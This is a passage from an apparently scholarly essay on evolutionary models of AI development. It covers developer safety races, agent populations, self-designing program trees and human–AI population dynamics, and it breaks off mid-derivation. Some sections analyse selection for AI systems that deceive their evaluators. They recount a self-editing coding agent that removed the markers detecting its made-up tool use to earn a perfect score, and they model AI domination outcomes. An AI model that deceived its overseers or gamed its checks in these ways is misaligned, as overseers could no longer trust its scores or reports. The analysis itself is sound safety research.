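Most of the evolutionary work on AI competition concerns developers, not AI systems. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a population of developers racing to dominate a field of AI. They used a theoretical model because data on such races is hard to get. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) sets out the underlying game. Two developers compete over many rounds, earning something from intermediate products in each, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a setback, and it may be reprimanded if caught.

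A stripped-down version shows how the outcome depends on the size of the risk. Ignore the intermediate earnings and reprimands, let unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, and let *p* be the probability that an unsafe developer loses everything. Two developers of the same kind split the prize, and an unsafe developer beats a safe one. Payoffs are per round, so finishing early raises them. In units of the whole prize divided by the length of a safe race, they are:

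| Payoff to | Racing a safe developer | Racing an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

If the risk *p* is below one third, unsafe development spreads and developers earn more than they would if all were safe. Between one third and two thirds, it still spreads, but they earn less than if all were safe, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above two thirds, either a safe or an unsafe population can resist newcomers of the other type, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. At a risk of 80 per cent, safe development takes over if more than about 43 per cent of developers start out safe.

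In the full model too, individual and collective interests conflict only under certain conditions. When a developer can achieve dominance quickly, those who ignore safety completely win the race and harm society. Han, Pereira and colleagues therefore see a case for regulation when the race is short, but warn that regulating at every level of risk and on every timescale could backfire. When dominance takes longer, they find conditions in which society would gain from encouraging more risk-taking. The weight policymakers should give that last result depends on whose losses the payoffs include. The stripped-down game counts only the developers, and a setback in AI development could hurt many other people.

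Later work changes one modeling choice at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places developers on networks, so that each races only against certain others. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a finite population and studies sanctions and rewards. It also adds developers who start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. Adding them did not make safe outcomes more common, although such reciprocity is a well-known way to sustain cooperation in repeated games. The reason may be that an opponent that skips precautions in the opening round is already ahead.

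Other models add a second population, of users. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists report developers' misdeeds and users can pay to follow the coverage. This can lead developers to make safe products and users to adopt them, unless the reporting is too unreliable or either the news or the safety measures cost too much. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose among five strategies for when to adopt its technology and how often to check it. Strong punishment makes safe development profitable in the long run, but if enforcement is weak, most developers can end up being unsafe.

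In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise race models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests and neglecting users. Open and proprietary AI models already coexist, serving different customers at different prices. The two-population models begin to account for users.

Recent experiments cast some doubt on how well the race model predicts behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) calculates that, in the evolutionary model, unsafe play should make up 99.2 per cent of choices when the risk is low, 98.0 per cent when it is medium and 1.9 per cent when it is high. But in the race game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses, higher maximum risk had no statistically clear effect on players' choices, which depended strongly on what their opponent had just done.

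*Humans Are More Diverse* also reports a pilot in which Qwen, a language model, played the race against itself. When the instructions described a technology race, Qwen never played unsafe at any level of risk. Under other cover stories with identical rules, it played unsafe up to about a third of the time. This shows that knowing the payoffs may not be enough to predict what an AI system will do. The pilot doesn't directly test the evolutionary model, which predicts how common a strategy becomes after many rounds of selection, not what one language model does when prompted.

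### Populations of AI agents

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) took their payoffs from the behaviour of real language models. In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of a move, and the program can read the opponent's code before it acts. The AI agents in their population all run on one model, Kimi-K2, and differ only in their instructions. Maximisers try to score as highly as they can, cooperators do the same without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceivers use deception where it helps.

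The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up a coin of its own colour but loses 2 when the opponent takes one. The agents could rewrite their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's earlier code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

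In the Coin Game, maximisers took over from every mixed starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators and deceivers could each form a stable population, so the result depended on which was more common at the start. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperators do well in the prisoner's dilemma because simple programs that reciprocate cooperation are effective, whereas good play in the Coin Game is harder to write as code.

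Deception did not win everywhere, which is encouraging, but the agents in this experiment never reproduced. They supplied a table of payoffs, and all the selection took place in the equation, which treats averages from ten runs as exact. (The equation as printed is also missing a pair of brackets that it needs to keep the shares adding up to one.) Fully visible code probably helps cooperators too, and few real competitors would reveal theirs.

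*An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) applies the replicator equation to training. Two populations of model instances compete for a human judge's approval, and each instance is either aligned or misaligned. If the judge is roughly neutral between the two models, both populations become aligned. If the judge strongly favours one model, Mattsson concludes that one population becomes aligned and the other misaligned. With the payoffs given, this seems to hold only if the judge favours that model when both are aligned but not when both are misaligned. If the judge favours it in both cases, no combination is stable, and the shares of aligned and misaligned instances cycle.

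Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents could keep one another working for people after people had lost control of them, whereas Ely and Szentes left people in charge of buying the machines. In Chassang's model, AI agents run farms, each guided by a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and they trade in pairs to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invest more win more new farms, which inherit their constitutions, so generosity to humans always lowers an agent's fitness.

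Chassang first analyses a simplified version with the replicator equation. Agents that share their beer and trade with anyone lose to selfish agents. If agents share and also refuse to trade with selfish partners, a lone selfish agent among them has nobody to trade with. But agents that share without enforcing anything do exactly as well in such a population, which is a tie on both conditions for evolutionary stability, so these non-enforcers can accumulate until selfish agents find enough partners. Requiring partners to enforce the rule as well creates the same problem one level up, because agents can drop the highest requirement without doing any worse.

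Chassang's norm enforcers refuse to trade with anyone whose principles are laxer than their own in any respect, including the principle of whom to trade with. A rare deviant can trade only with other deviants, so a population of norm enforcers is evolutionarily stable, but so is an entirely selfish population. If norm enforcers send half their beer to humans, selfish agents take over once they exceed a third of the population.

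Chassang then had a language model, gpt-6-luna, make the decisions on 100 farms over 100 rounds. In each round, 40 farms changed hands, and the language model revised the constitutions based on recent results. The figures below are averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
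| Shares, trades with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Shares, refuses selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of their beer than simple enforcers did, but barely more beer in total, because they turned down so many trades. More importantly, norm enforcers did not last. In the final twenty rounds, populations that began with any of the first three constitutions sent only about 6 per cent of their beer to humans.

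The Moran process helps explain why a type that is stable under the replicator equation might fail. Suppose a population of ten consists of selfish agents and norm enforcers that share half their beer. By Chassang's formulas, one selfish agent takes over from nine norm enforcers about 2.6 per cent of the time, but one norm enforcer takes over from nine selfish agents about 0.005 per cent of the time. If new variants keep appearing at a very low rate, the population consists entirely of norm enforcers about 0.2 per cent of the time, and less in larger populations.

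Chassang's remedy is the pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares, and excludes others, only when its own type is in a large enough majority. In the two-type model, with suitable thresholds, it dominates the population at least half of the time when new variants are very rare. The simulated version, which always shares something, did better than the other three throughout, although it also became less generous. This seems an improvement, but in the theoretical version humans get nothing from pragmatic agents that are in the minority. Chassang acknowledges that the scheme works only if agents can read one another's constitutions and no agent can produce alone.

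This model describes the copying of whole agents, which did not happen in the Hugging Face intrusion. Chassang argues that ideas were evolving there instead. One agent left its findings on a shared message board, along with a mistaken account of how their task was scored, and a later agent accepted both. This is good evidence of inheritance, but not of selection between rival ideas.

### New types and changing payoffs

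All these applications are limited because the replicator equation cannot introduce new types and takes payoffs as given. If a type's share is zero, the share's rate of change is also zero, so the type never appears. Adding mutation only moves individuals between types already in the model.

A favourable result may therefore not hold once a new type appears. The fine of 1.5 made careful systems win the software game, but only against the one rival in the table. Suppose a new type cuts corners and spends 0.7 per job on hiding this, which avoids the fine. It earns 3.3 against a careful system, where another careful system would earn 3, and 1.3 against its own kind, where a careful system would earn 1. The hiding type takes over, and the average payoff falls to 1.3, below the 2 it would have been with no fine.

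Chassang's simulation suggests that the problem can arise in practice. The language model could rewrite constitutions in ways not covered by any list of types, and generosity mostly declined gradually. The model weakened principles about humans, made them conditional, or replaced them with notes about seed yields. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken such a principle than to restore it. Some models of AI systems that design their successors do allow new types, but they require assumptions about which designs are possible.

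Modellers can partly answer the complaint about payoffs by measuring them, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did, or simulating them, as Zhong and colleagues did. *Replicator Dynamics* also mentions models in which the game changes as the population does. But measured payoffs apply only to the systems and conditions in the experiment, and the next release of a model could change every entry in the payoff table.

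The equation can still show how far conditions would have to change to overturn a conclusion. With the fine in place, hiding is profitable if it costs less than 1 per job. Before relying on the fine, a regulator could look for the cheapest way to evade it, without knowing which developer would try.

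## What changes when AI systems design their successors?

The replicator equation assumes that successors belong to their parent's type, or change type with known probabilities. Once AI systems help to design the next generation, successors can differ from their parents in ways that nobody listed in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), for example, describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The system tests each edited version on a coding benchmark and picks parents for further edits from an archive of earlier versions. A version's effect on later generations depends partly on how many successors it has and partly on how they differ from it, and the Price equation separates these two effects.

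### The Price equation

Suppose three equally common models have honesty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on an open-ended scale, so the average is 0.6. The most honest model leaves one successor, the middle one leaves two and the least honest leaves three. If the successors were exact copies, the six of them would average (0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3)/6 = 0.5, so selection lowers average honesty by 0.1. If the developers also retrain every successor, adding 0.15 to its score, the new average is 0.65, which is 0.05 higher than the original.

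George Price, who also helped to define evolutionarily stable strategies, found a general formula for this calculation. Let *x*ᵢ be the population share of type *i*, *z*ᵢ its trait (here, honesty), and *w*ᵢ its relative fitness, meaning its fitness divided by the population average. After one generation, the successors of type *i* make up a share *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ of the population. If their trait differs from their parent's by Δ*z*ᵢ on average, the new population average is the sum of *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) over all types. Subtracting the old average, which is the sum of *x*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, leaves

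change in average = Σ *x*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)*z*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ

Since relative fitness averages 1, the sum on the left is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the selection term, which is negative when types with more of the trait leave fewer successors. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term, the average change between parent and successor, weighted by the number of successors. In the example, the relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the selection term is −0.1, and the transmission term is 0.15. The weighting matters if developers treat successors differently. Retraining only the successor of the most honest model would raise the average by 0.025, while retraining only the successors of the least honest model would raise it by 0.075.

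Retraining raises average honesty faster than market selection lowers it, so the average would start to fall if the retraining stopped. A developer who tracked only the average might wrongly conclude that the market rewards honesty.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) calls the equation a notational description of change. The equation holds for any trait and any cause of change, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses and the changes for each generation. Frank also writes the selection term as the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, and uses the same decomposition for the algorithms that train neural networks. This form explains why selection tends to weaken as variation decreases. If every successor in the example leaves as many successors as its parent did, the selection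 term shrinks to about −0.07 in the next generation.

### When average fitness must rise

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. The selection term is then the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. If every successor has exactly its parent's fitness, the transmission term is zero and

change in average fitness = Var(*f*) / average fitness

Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Rising fitness is no evidence that anything people care about is improving. In the honesty example, average fitness would rise from 2 to about 2.33 while average honesty (without retraining) fell from 0.6 to 0.5.

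The theorem also requires each type's fitness to stay fixed. In the software game with hidden damage, selection alone lowered the average payoff from 3 to 2 because a system's payoff depended on its partners. Average fitness can also fall when successors differ from their parents. If each successor in the honesty example produced an average of 0.5 fewer successors than its parent, average fitness would fall from 2 to about 1.83.

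### Survival of the flattest

The selection-mutation model adds such changes to a fixed list of types. Each type *j* leaves *f*ⱼ offspring, and a fraction *Q*ᵢⱼ of them belong to type *i*. The number of individuals of type *i* in the next generation is therefore

*Q*ᵢ₁*f*₁*n*₁ + *Q*ᵢ₂*f*₂*n*₂ + …

Under fairly mild conditions, repeating this step leads to a stable mix of types, and the population then grows by a constant factor per generation. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines fitness and mutation, and it can be well below the fitness of the best type.

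Suppose a highly capable but fragile model produces four successors, of which 40 per cent work, while a less capable but more robust model produces two, of which 90 per cent work. If broken successors produce none of their own, the fragile model's working descendants multiply by 1.6 per generation and the robust model's by 1.8, so the robust model's descendants take over. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because they picture fitness as a landscape in which a population on a low, broad hill can outcompete one on a tall, narrow peak.

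*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which Kenneth Harris of University College London wrote in April 2026, gives a formula for a bell-shaped peak. Let *f*ₘₐₓ be the height of the peak, *s* its width, *σ* the typical size of a mutation in each trait, and *d* the number of traits. With *ν* = *σ*²/*s*², the long-run growth factor is

*f*ₘₐₓ × [2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))]^(*d*/2)

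With two traits, a peak of height 4 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a factor of about 1.53. A peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide gives 1.81, so the lower peak wins. If mutations are a tenth as large, the factors become 3.62 and 1.98, and the taller peak wins. The penalty also grows with the number of traits that mutation can disturb.

Experiments support the prediction. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a competition between two viroids, which are virus-like RNA pathogens of plants. One reproduced quickly, but mutations often disrupted its structure, while the other reproduced slowly and tolerated mutations better. The fast one won under normal conditions, but the slow one had the advantage when the experimenters irradiated the plants with ultraviolet light, which causes mutations.

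Enough mutation can also overwhelm selection. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) studies the error threshold, the mutation rate above which a population loses its genetic information. In the shop example, closers similarly die out once distillation turns more than about 15 per cent of their successors into solvers.

For AI, this suggests studying how a model's traits change when other people fine-tune it. If safe behaviour disappears after light retraining, it may not last in a population of modified models, even if customers prefer the original.

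### Harris's tree of programs

An AI system that writes its successor might change almost everything at once, and later systems are very unlikely to return to the old program. Harris therefore replaces the fixed list of types with an infinite tree whose root is the first program. Each program has a set of possible successors, with a probability for each, and can appear in only one generation. The number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so the supply is effectively endless.

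In the model, a program's code determines which successors it is likely to propose. People decide how much computing power to give those successors, and this amount is the program's fitness. They might base it on the program's performance at a computational task, or on their own judgement after talking to it.

Whether a lineage lasts depends on more than the fitness of the program that started it. If one copy of a program has *Z* descendants in generation *s*, counted in units of computing power, its lineage exponent is the value that *Z*^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* increases. This equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the average fitness within the lineage. The logarithm of the exponent is the lineage's long-run growth rate. For example, suppose one lineage's average fitness alternates between 3 and 1, while another's is always 1.8. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 2, but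 its exponent is only √3, or about 1.73. After ten generations it has grown 243-fold, and the second about 357-fold.

A program's exponent is at least as high as any of its descendants' exponents, because their growth counts towards its own. In the simplest case, where every lineage settles to a definite exponent, any lineage with a lower exponent than the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however fast it grows at first.

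Harris illustrates this with a binary tree. The root has fitness 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on.

| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 2 |
| Better child of the root | 1.5 | 2 |
| Worse child of the root | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better child of the better child | 1.75 | 2 |
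| Worse child of the better child | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Each exponent equals the highest fitness that the program's descendants can approach. For the root this is 2, which no program reaches. The better child's lineage makes up half of the population in the first generation, 75 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third. In each generation, only the program reached by taking the better branch every time has a lineage that will last. The worse child of the better child is fitter than the root, but its lineage dies out because later improvements can't make up for taking the worse branch at the second step.

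Average fitness rises in this tree because every program can produce something better than itself, which the general model does not guarantee. If each program could propose only successors half as fit as itself, average fitness would fall towards zero. People can withhold computing power from bad designs, but they can only give it to designs that a program has proposed.

A good program can also be a poor designer. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that when coding agents edit themselves, an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. Its method instead judges an agent by the combined benchmark performance of its descendants, which is similar in spirit to a lineage exponent. Those descendants can't be observed in advance, so the system estimates their performance from the ones already produced.

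### Locked copies

Harris then considers what would make fitness rise. One possible condition is that every program has at least a fixed chance, *η*, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees a long-run growth factor of at least *η* times the highest reachable fitness, but the guarantee is weak. If *η* is 5 per cent and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the guaranteed factor is only 0.1. Even under this condition, average fitness may rise and fall forever.

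A stronger condition, which Harris calls *η*-locking, is that every program has a probability of at least *η* of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Under this condition, if reachable fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

To see why, suppose again that the limit is 2 and *η* is 5 per cent, and call all locked copies with fitness above 1.94 the elite. Once a program with fitness 1.95 has appeared, its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation, so the elite eventually grows at least that fast. Most programs outside the elite have a fitness of 1.94 or less. Some unlocked programs have higher fitness, but at least 5 per cent of their successors join the elite, so each adds at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 programs to the population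 outside it. That population can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.94 per generation, and the elite takes over. The same argument works for any level closer to 2.

Locked copies preserve each success, so a run of bad designs cannot undo it. The archive in *Darwin Gödel Machine* is similar, except that its agents can become parents of new designs.

The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes. If a locked program with fitness 2 starts a millionth as common as one with fitness 1.95, the two become equally common after about 550 generations, which is well over a century at one generation every three months. The theorem also assumes that a program's fitness never changes, whereas a real locked model would probably lose customers as their needs changed.

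The outcome also depends on whether fitness has an upper limit. Without one, a new program can be so fit that its successors outnumber all the locked copies made so far, even if most of those successors are failures. Very poor programs can then repeatedly make up a large share of the population while average fitness reaches new highs. People could impose a limit, for example by allocating computing power according to a test with a maximum score.

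Even when fitness converges to its maximum, people benefit only if highly fit programs are also useful. Harris proves that if a program's expected usefulness is a bounded and continuous function of its fitness, the population's expected usefulness converges to the value of that function at maximum fitness. This gives little assurance of safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe. Even if only one program in 100,000 is bad, a population of a million contains ten bad ones.

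Some systems already depart from the tree. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the part of the system that proposes changes has access to the whole archive of earlier agents and their results, and can modify its own method of proposing changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lineages attempted the same task and uses the comparison to guide new edits. In Harris's model, the successors a program proposes depend only on the program itself. If lineages can learn from one another, each lineage's prospects depend on what the others discover, and a program no longer has its own lineage exponent. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out communication and the merging of code.

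### How fast can a population adapt?

Lo and Zhao do derive speeds in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, using a much simpler set of behaviours. As in the earlier coin-tossing example, only one of two actions leads to offspring in each generation. If action A succeeds with probability *p*, a type grows fastest in the long run when each member independently chooses A with probability *p*. A type that chooses it with some other probability *f* has a lower long-run growth rate, and the shortfall is

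*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Information theorists know this formula as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lo and Zhao call the shortfall "growth regret" and measure how quickly it disappears after the environment changes.

In the main example, *p* changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already chooses A with probability 0.6. The rest still use 0.4, which lowers their growth rate by about 0.081 per generation. Under Darwinian evolution, the well-adapted minority has to take over. Under Lamarckian evolution, inherited learning also closes 10 per cent of the majority's remaining gap to 0.6 in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, each variant first closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator then picks the variant it judges best, and that variant learns as in the Lamarckian case.

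Lo and Zhao simulated each process 200,000 times. The table gives the average number of generations until the whole population's growth regret fell to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

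Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare type to become common. With an advantage of 0.081 per generation, a type that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 114 generations to reach half of the population. After that, selection is not much slower than learning, with regret eventually shrinking at about 0.16 per generation under Darwinian evolution and 0.21 under Lamarckian evolution. The rate under agent-directed evolution with one variant is 0.82. If developers already had a good supply of well-adapted models, choosing among them would therefore be much more competitive than the table suggests.

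Inherited learning can slow adaptation. If individuals close only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, reducing regret to 1 per cent takes 223 generations, compared with 145 for selection alone. As the majority slowly improves, the well-adapted minority loses its advantage and stops spreading before it takes over. In this example, Lamarckian evolution adapts faster in the long run than selection alone only if learning closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation.

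Each additional variant speeds up adaptation, but by less than the one before. Since no variant can close more than half of the gap, an agent that generates ten variants adapts less than twice as fast as one that generates a single variant. Lo and Zhao also calculate how many variants an agent should generate to adapt with the fewest resources, if each variant uses 5 per cent as much as a generation of learning. With the same rate of learning, the best number is nine if a variant can close the whole gap, five if it can close up to half, and three if it can close up to a fifth. So an agent that tries to save resources may generate fewer variants on harder problems.

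Agent-directed evolution ranks above Lamarckian evolution almost directly because of Lo and Zhao's assumptions. It includes all the learning in the Lamarckian version, and its variants never make things worse, whereas in Harris's tree every proposed successor could be worse than its parent. Lo and Zhao also hold the quality of search and learning fixed across generations, so their model leaves out the feedback that makes recursive self-improvement distinctive. Their figures are best read as a comparison of mechanisms under favourable conditions, not as a forecast of AI progress.

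### Deception as part of fitness

Faster adaptation is good for people only if fitness depends on traits that benefit them. Harris considers a case where people allocate computing power to a system partly because it is useful and partly because it deceives them about its usefulness. He models fitness as the sum of a contribution from each trait. He also assumes that the two traits are inherited independently, so deceptive systems are no better or worse than honest ones at designing useful successors.

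Suppose usefulness can contribute up to 5 to fitness and deception up to 3. Because the traits are independent, some lineage can eventually approach both maxima. With locked copies, average fitness converges to the highest reachable total, 8, which requires maximising both traits. Selection therefore produces systems that are as useful and as deceptive as possible. Even if deception contributed at most 0.1, deceptive systems would eventually take over, although their advantage over equally useful honest ones would be only 2 per cent per generation.

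Harris proves the result only for systems that can have both traits in full. In practice the traits might compete, for instance if a system has limited computing power for each task and manipulating the evaluator uses some of it. Average fitness still converges to the highest reachable total, but the population then settles at whichever combination of traits gives that total.

Let *d* be the fraction of the budget that goes to deception. If both activities have constant returns, fitness is 5(1 − *d*) + 3*d*, which is highest at *d* = 0, so selection eliminates deception. If deception could contribute up to 6 instead of 3, selection would eliminate usefulness. If both activities have diminishing returns, selection favours a mix of the two. For example, if fitness is 5√(1 − *d*) + 3√*d*, the fittest system spends about 26 per cent of its budget on deception. Usefulness then contributes 4.29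 instead of 5, and deception contributes 1.54, about half of its maximum.

Better evaluators might reduce deception's maximum contribution from 3 to 1. With diminishing returns, the best system would then spend about 4 per cent of its budget on deception, and usefulness would contribute 4.90. Some deception persists because the first small amount adds more than the usefulness it displaces. A trade-off therefore protects people fully only if even a little deception loses a system more than it gains.

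### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. He accepts that systems might still exploit flaws in the test (reward hacking), but this would not specifically favour the ability to deceive people.

In terms of the Price equation, the proposal is meant to make the covariance between deception and fitness zero. This could work if deceiving people had no effect on the score and did not tend to accompany another trait that the test rewards. But with zero covariance, selection would not reduce deception either. The average level of deception would then depend on the transmission term, which the systems that design their successors largely determine.

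Human judges can make selection work against deception if they catch enough of it. Suppose a deceptive act adds 1 to a system's fitness when it succeeds and subtracts 4 when a judge notices it. Selection then works against deception as long as judges notice more than one act in five. But selection also favours whatever helps deceptive acts escape notice, so a detection rate that is high enough today may later be too low.

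Objective tests also leave out much of what people want from AI systems. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but it cannot easily check whether advice is candid. Taking human judgement out of the fitness function therefore removes selection for qualities like candour.

Automated tests may not prevent deception even in the narrower sense. Lo and Zhao recount a case from *Darwin Gödel Machine* in which researchers used markers in the agent's logs to detect whether it had made up tool use. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers. No human took part in the scoring, so Harris would presumably count this as reward hacking. But anyone who relied on the score would have been as wrong about the agent as if it had lied to them.

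Lo and Zhao also model an evaluator with the wrong target. In their set-up, suppose choosing A with probability 0.6 is best, but the evaluator rewards variants for getting close to 0.55. The agents then approach 0.55 quickly. Generating more variants only gets them there sooner, and progress looks excellent throughout by the evaluator's measure.

In that model, selection eventually corrects the mistake because actual success still determines which individuals leave offspring, but the correction can be extremely slow. Individuals that use 0.6 have a growth advantage of only about 0.005 per generation over those that use 0.55, so if they start at one in 10,000, they need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half of the population. Selection takes much longer to correct a nearly correct evaluator than a badly wrong one, although the nearly correct one does less damage per generation.

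Harris's model has no such correction, because the evaluator's decision about computing power is itself the fitness function. This seems to matter more than whether the criteria are objective or human. An objective test is a weak safeguard if systems design their successors to pass it and their scores on it determine which successors survive. Developers could instead let systems optimise for one set of tests and allocate computing power using separate evidence that the systems cannot see or alter, such as audits of how deployed copies behaved. Harris's result would still apply to deception that fooled the auditors, but a trick that worked only on the original tests would no longer get a lineage more computing power.

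Keeping the evidence separate will be harder if AI systems also do the evaluating. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes an earlier system, Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves together with the coding agent it reviews. The reviewer supplies an additional signal before the full benchmark, so people still choose the final test. Harris assumes that people control the fitness function, which would no longer be true if reviewers also made the final decision.

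## When does selection favour AI systems that benefit people?

In Harris's model, people decide which AI systems get computing power, but the systems' behaviour has no effect on the people. In practice, AI systems might make people healthier and better equipped, or take resources that people need. Either would change how much people can do for AI systems. Models of two interacting populations include effects in both directions.

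### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently worked out the standard equations for two interacting species in the 1920s. Let *H* be the number of people and *A* the amount of AI, in units chosen so that each population would level off at 100 if the other were absent. Then

d*H*/d*t* = *aH*(100 − *H* + *uA*)/100

d*A*/d*t* = *bA*(100 − *A* + *vH*)/100

The constants *a* and *b* are the populations' growth rates when both are rare. The coefficient *u* is the number of extra people the environment can support for each unit of AI, and *v* is the extra AI it can support for each person. If both coefficients are negative, the populations compete. If both are positive, each benefits from the other, which biologists call mutualism.

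| Effect of AI on people (*u*) | Effect of people on AI (*v*) | People level off at | AI levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 120 |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the AI population benefits from people and eliminates them anyway. This can happen only because AI can survive without people. If it could not, the 100 in its equation would become zero, and people would level off at about 63 and AI at about 31. Each unit of AI would still do as much harm, but people would survive because the AI population would shrink as theirs did.

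In a mutualism, where *u* and *v* are both positive, the two populations grow without limit if the product of *u* and *v* is 1 or more, because each keeps enlarging the other. A realistic model needs an extra term to cap the benefit.

All these numbers are hard to estimate for real people and AI systems. AI that improves medicine or farming would raise *u*, and data centres that take electricity or land would lower it. People build the data centres and pay for the services, so *v* is surely positive today, and the amount of AI that could sustain itself without people is presumably close to zero. If the unit of AI is a chip, *u* also changes whenever chips become more powerful.

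A more fundamental problem is that the Lotka–Volterra equations treat *u* as a constant, when it depends on how AI systems behave and therefore on which types have spread. The equations can be used to work out the consequences of AI that benefits people, but not to explain why such AI would be common.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a more elaborate model of mutualism. Every person and AI system has a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a level of freedom to develop. The state of the whole society gets a score, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development, and falls with conflict. The society always moves in the direction that raises this score fastest, and an extra term prevents runaway growth. Chakraborty proves that if self-limitation, governance and the penalties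 for conflict are strong enough relative to mutual benefit, the society ends up in the same state wherever it starts.

Chakraborty also simulated a simplified version with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination, and 7.0 per cent to a state with little benefit for anyone. AI domination mostly occurred when AI was highly developed at the start. Removing governance reduced an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320. Excessive governance suppressed AI development, which reduced the index to 0.352.

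The percentages depend on invented parameters and on the range of starting points, and Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency, not as measurements. The simulations have several possible end states, so they cannot meet the condition in the theorem. The full model also assumes much of what it would need to show, because its society always moves towards a higher score for coexistence. It includes no competition between types of AI, so it cannot show whether a helpful type would lose out to an unhelpful one.

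### How helping people could pay

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. In their paper on humans and AI, Lo and Zhao investigate when natural selection would lead to this outcome.

In each generation, or cycle of training and deployment, an instance (a fixed amount of compute, as before) either helps people, for example by maintaining infrastructure, or is self-directed. Helping uses up a fraction *c* of the resources the instance would otherwise spend on multiplying. A self-directed instance spends all its resources on multiplying. Each type is defined by an inherited probability *f* of helping, so a fraction *f* of its instances help in any generation.

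In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* successors and a helpful one leaves *m*(1 − *c*). With probability *p*, a shared failure occurs, such as a flaw in common weights, a hardware shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then leave successors only if something restores them. People restore helpful instances with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people target their help. Each instance that people restore leaves one successor. If instances can also repair themselves, this adds *h* successors for every instance, helpful or not.

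A type therefore multiplies by *m*(1 − *cf*) in a normal generation and by *h* + *fs* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*) after a failure. Its long-run growth rate is

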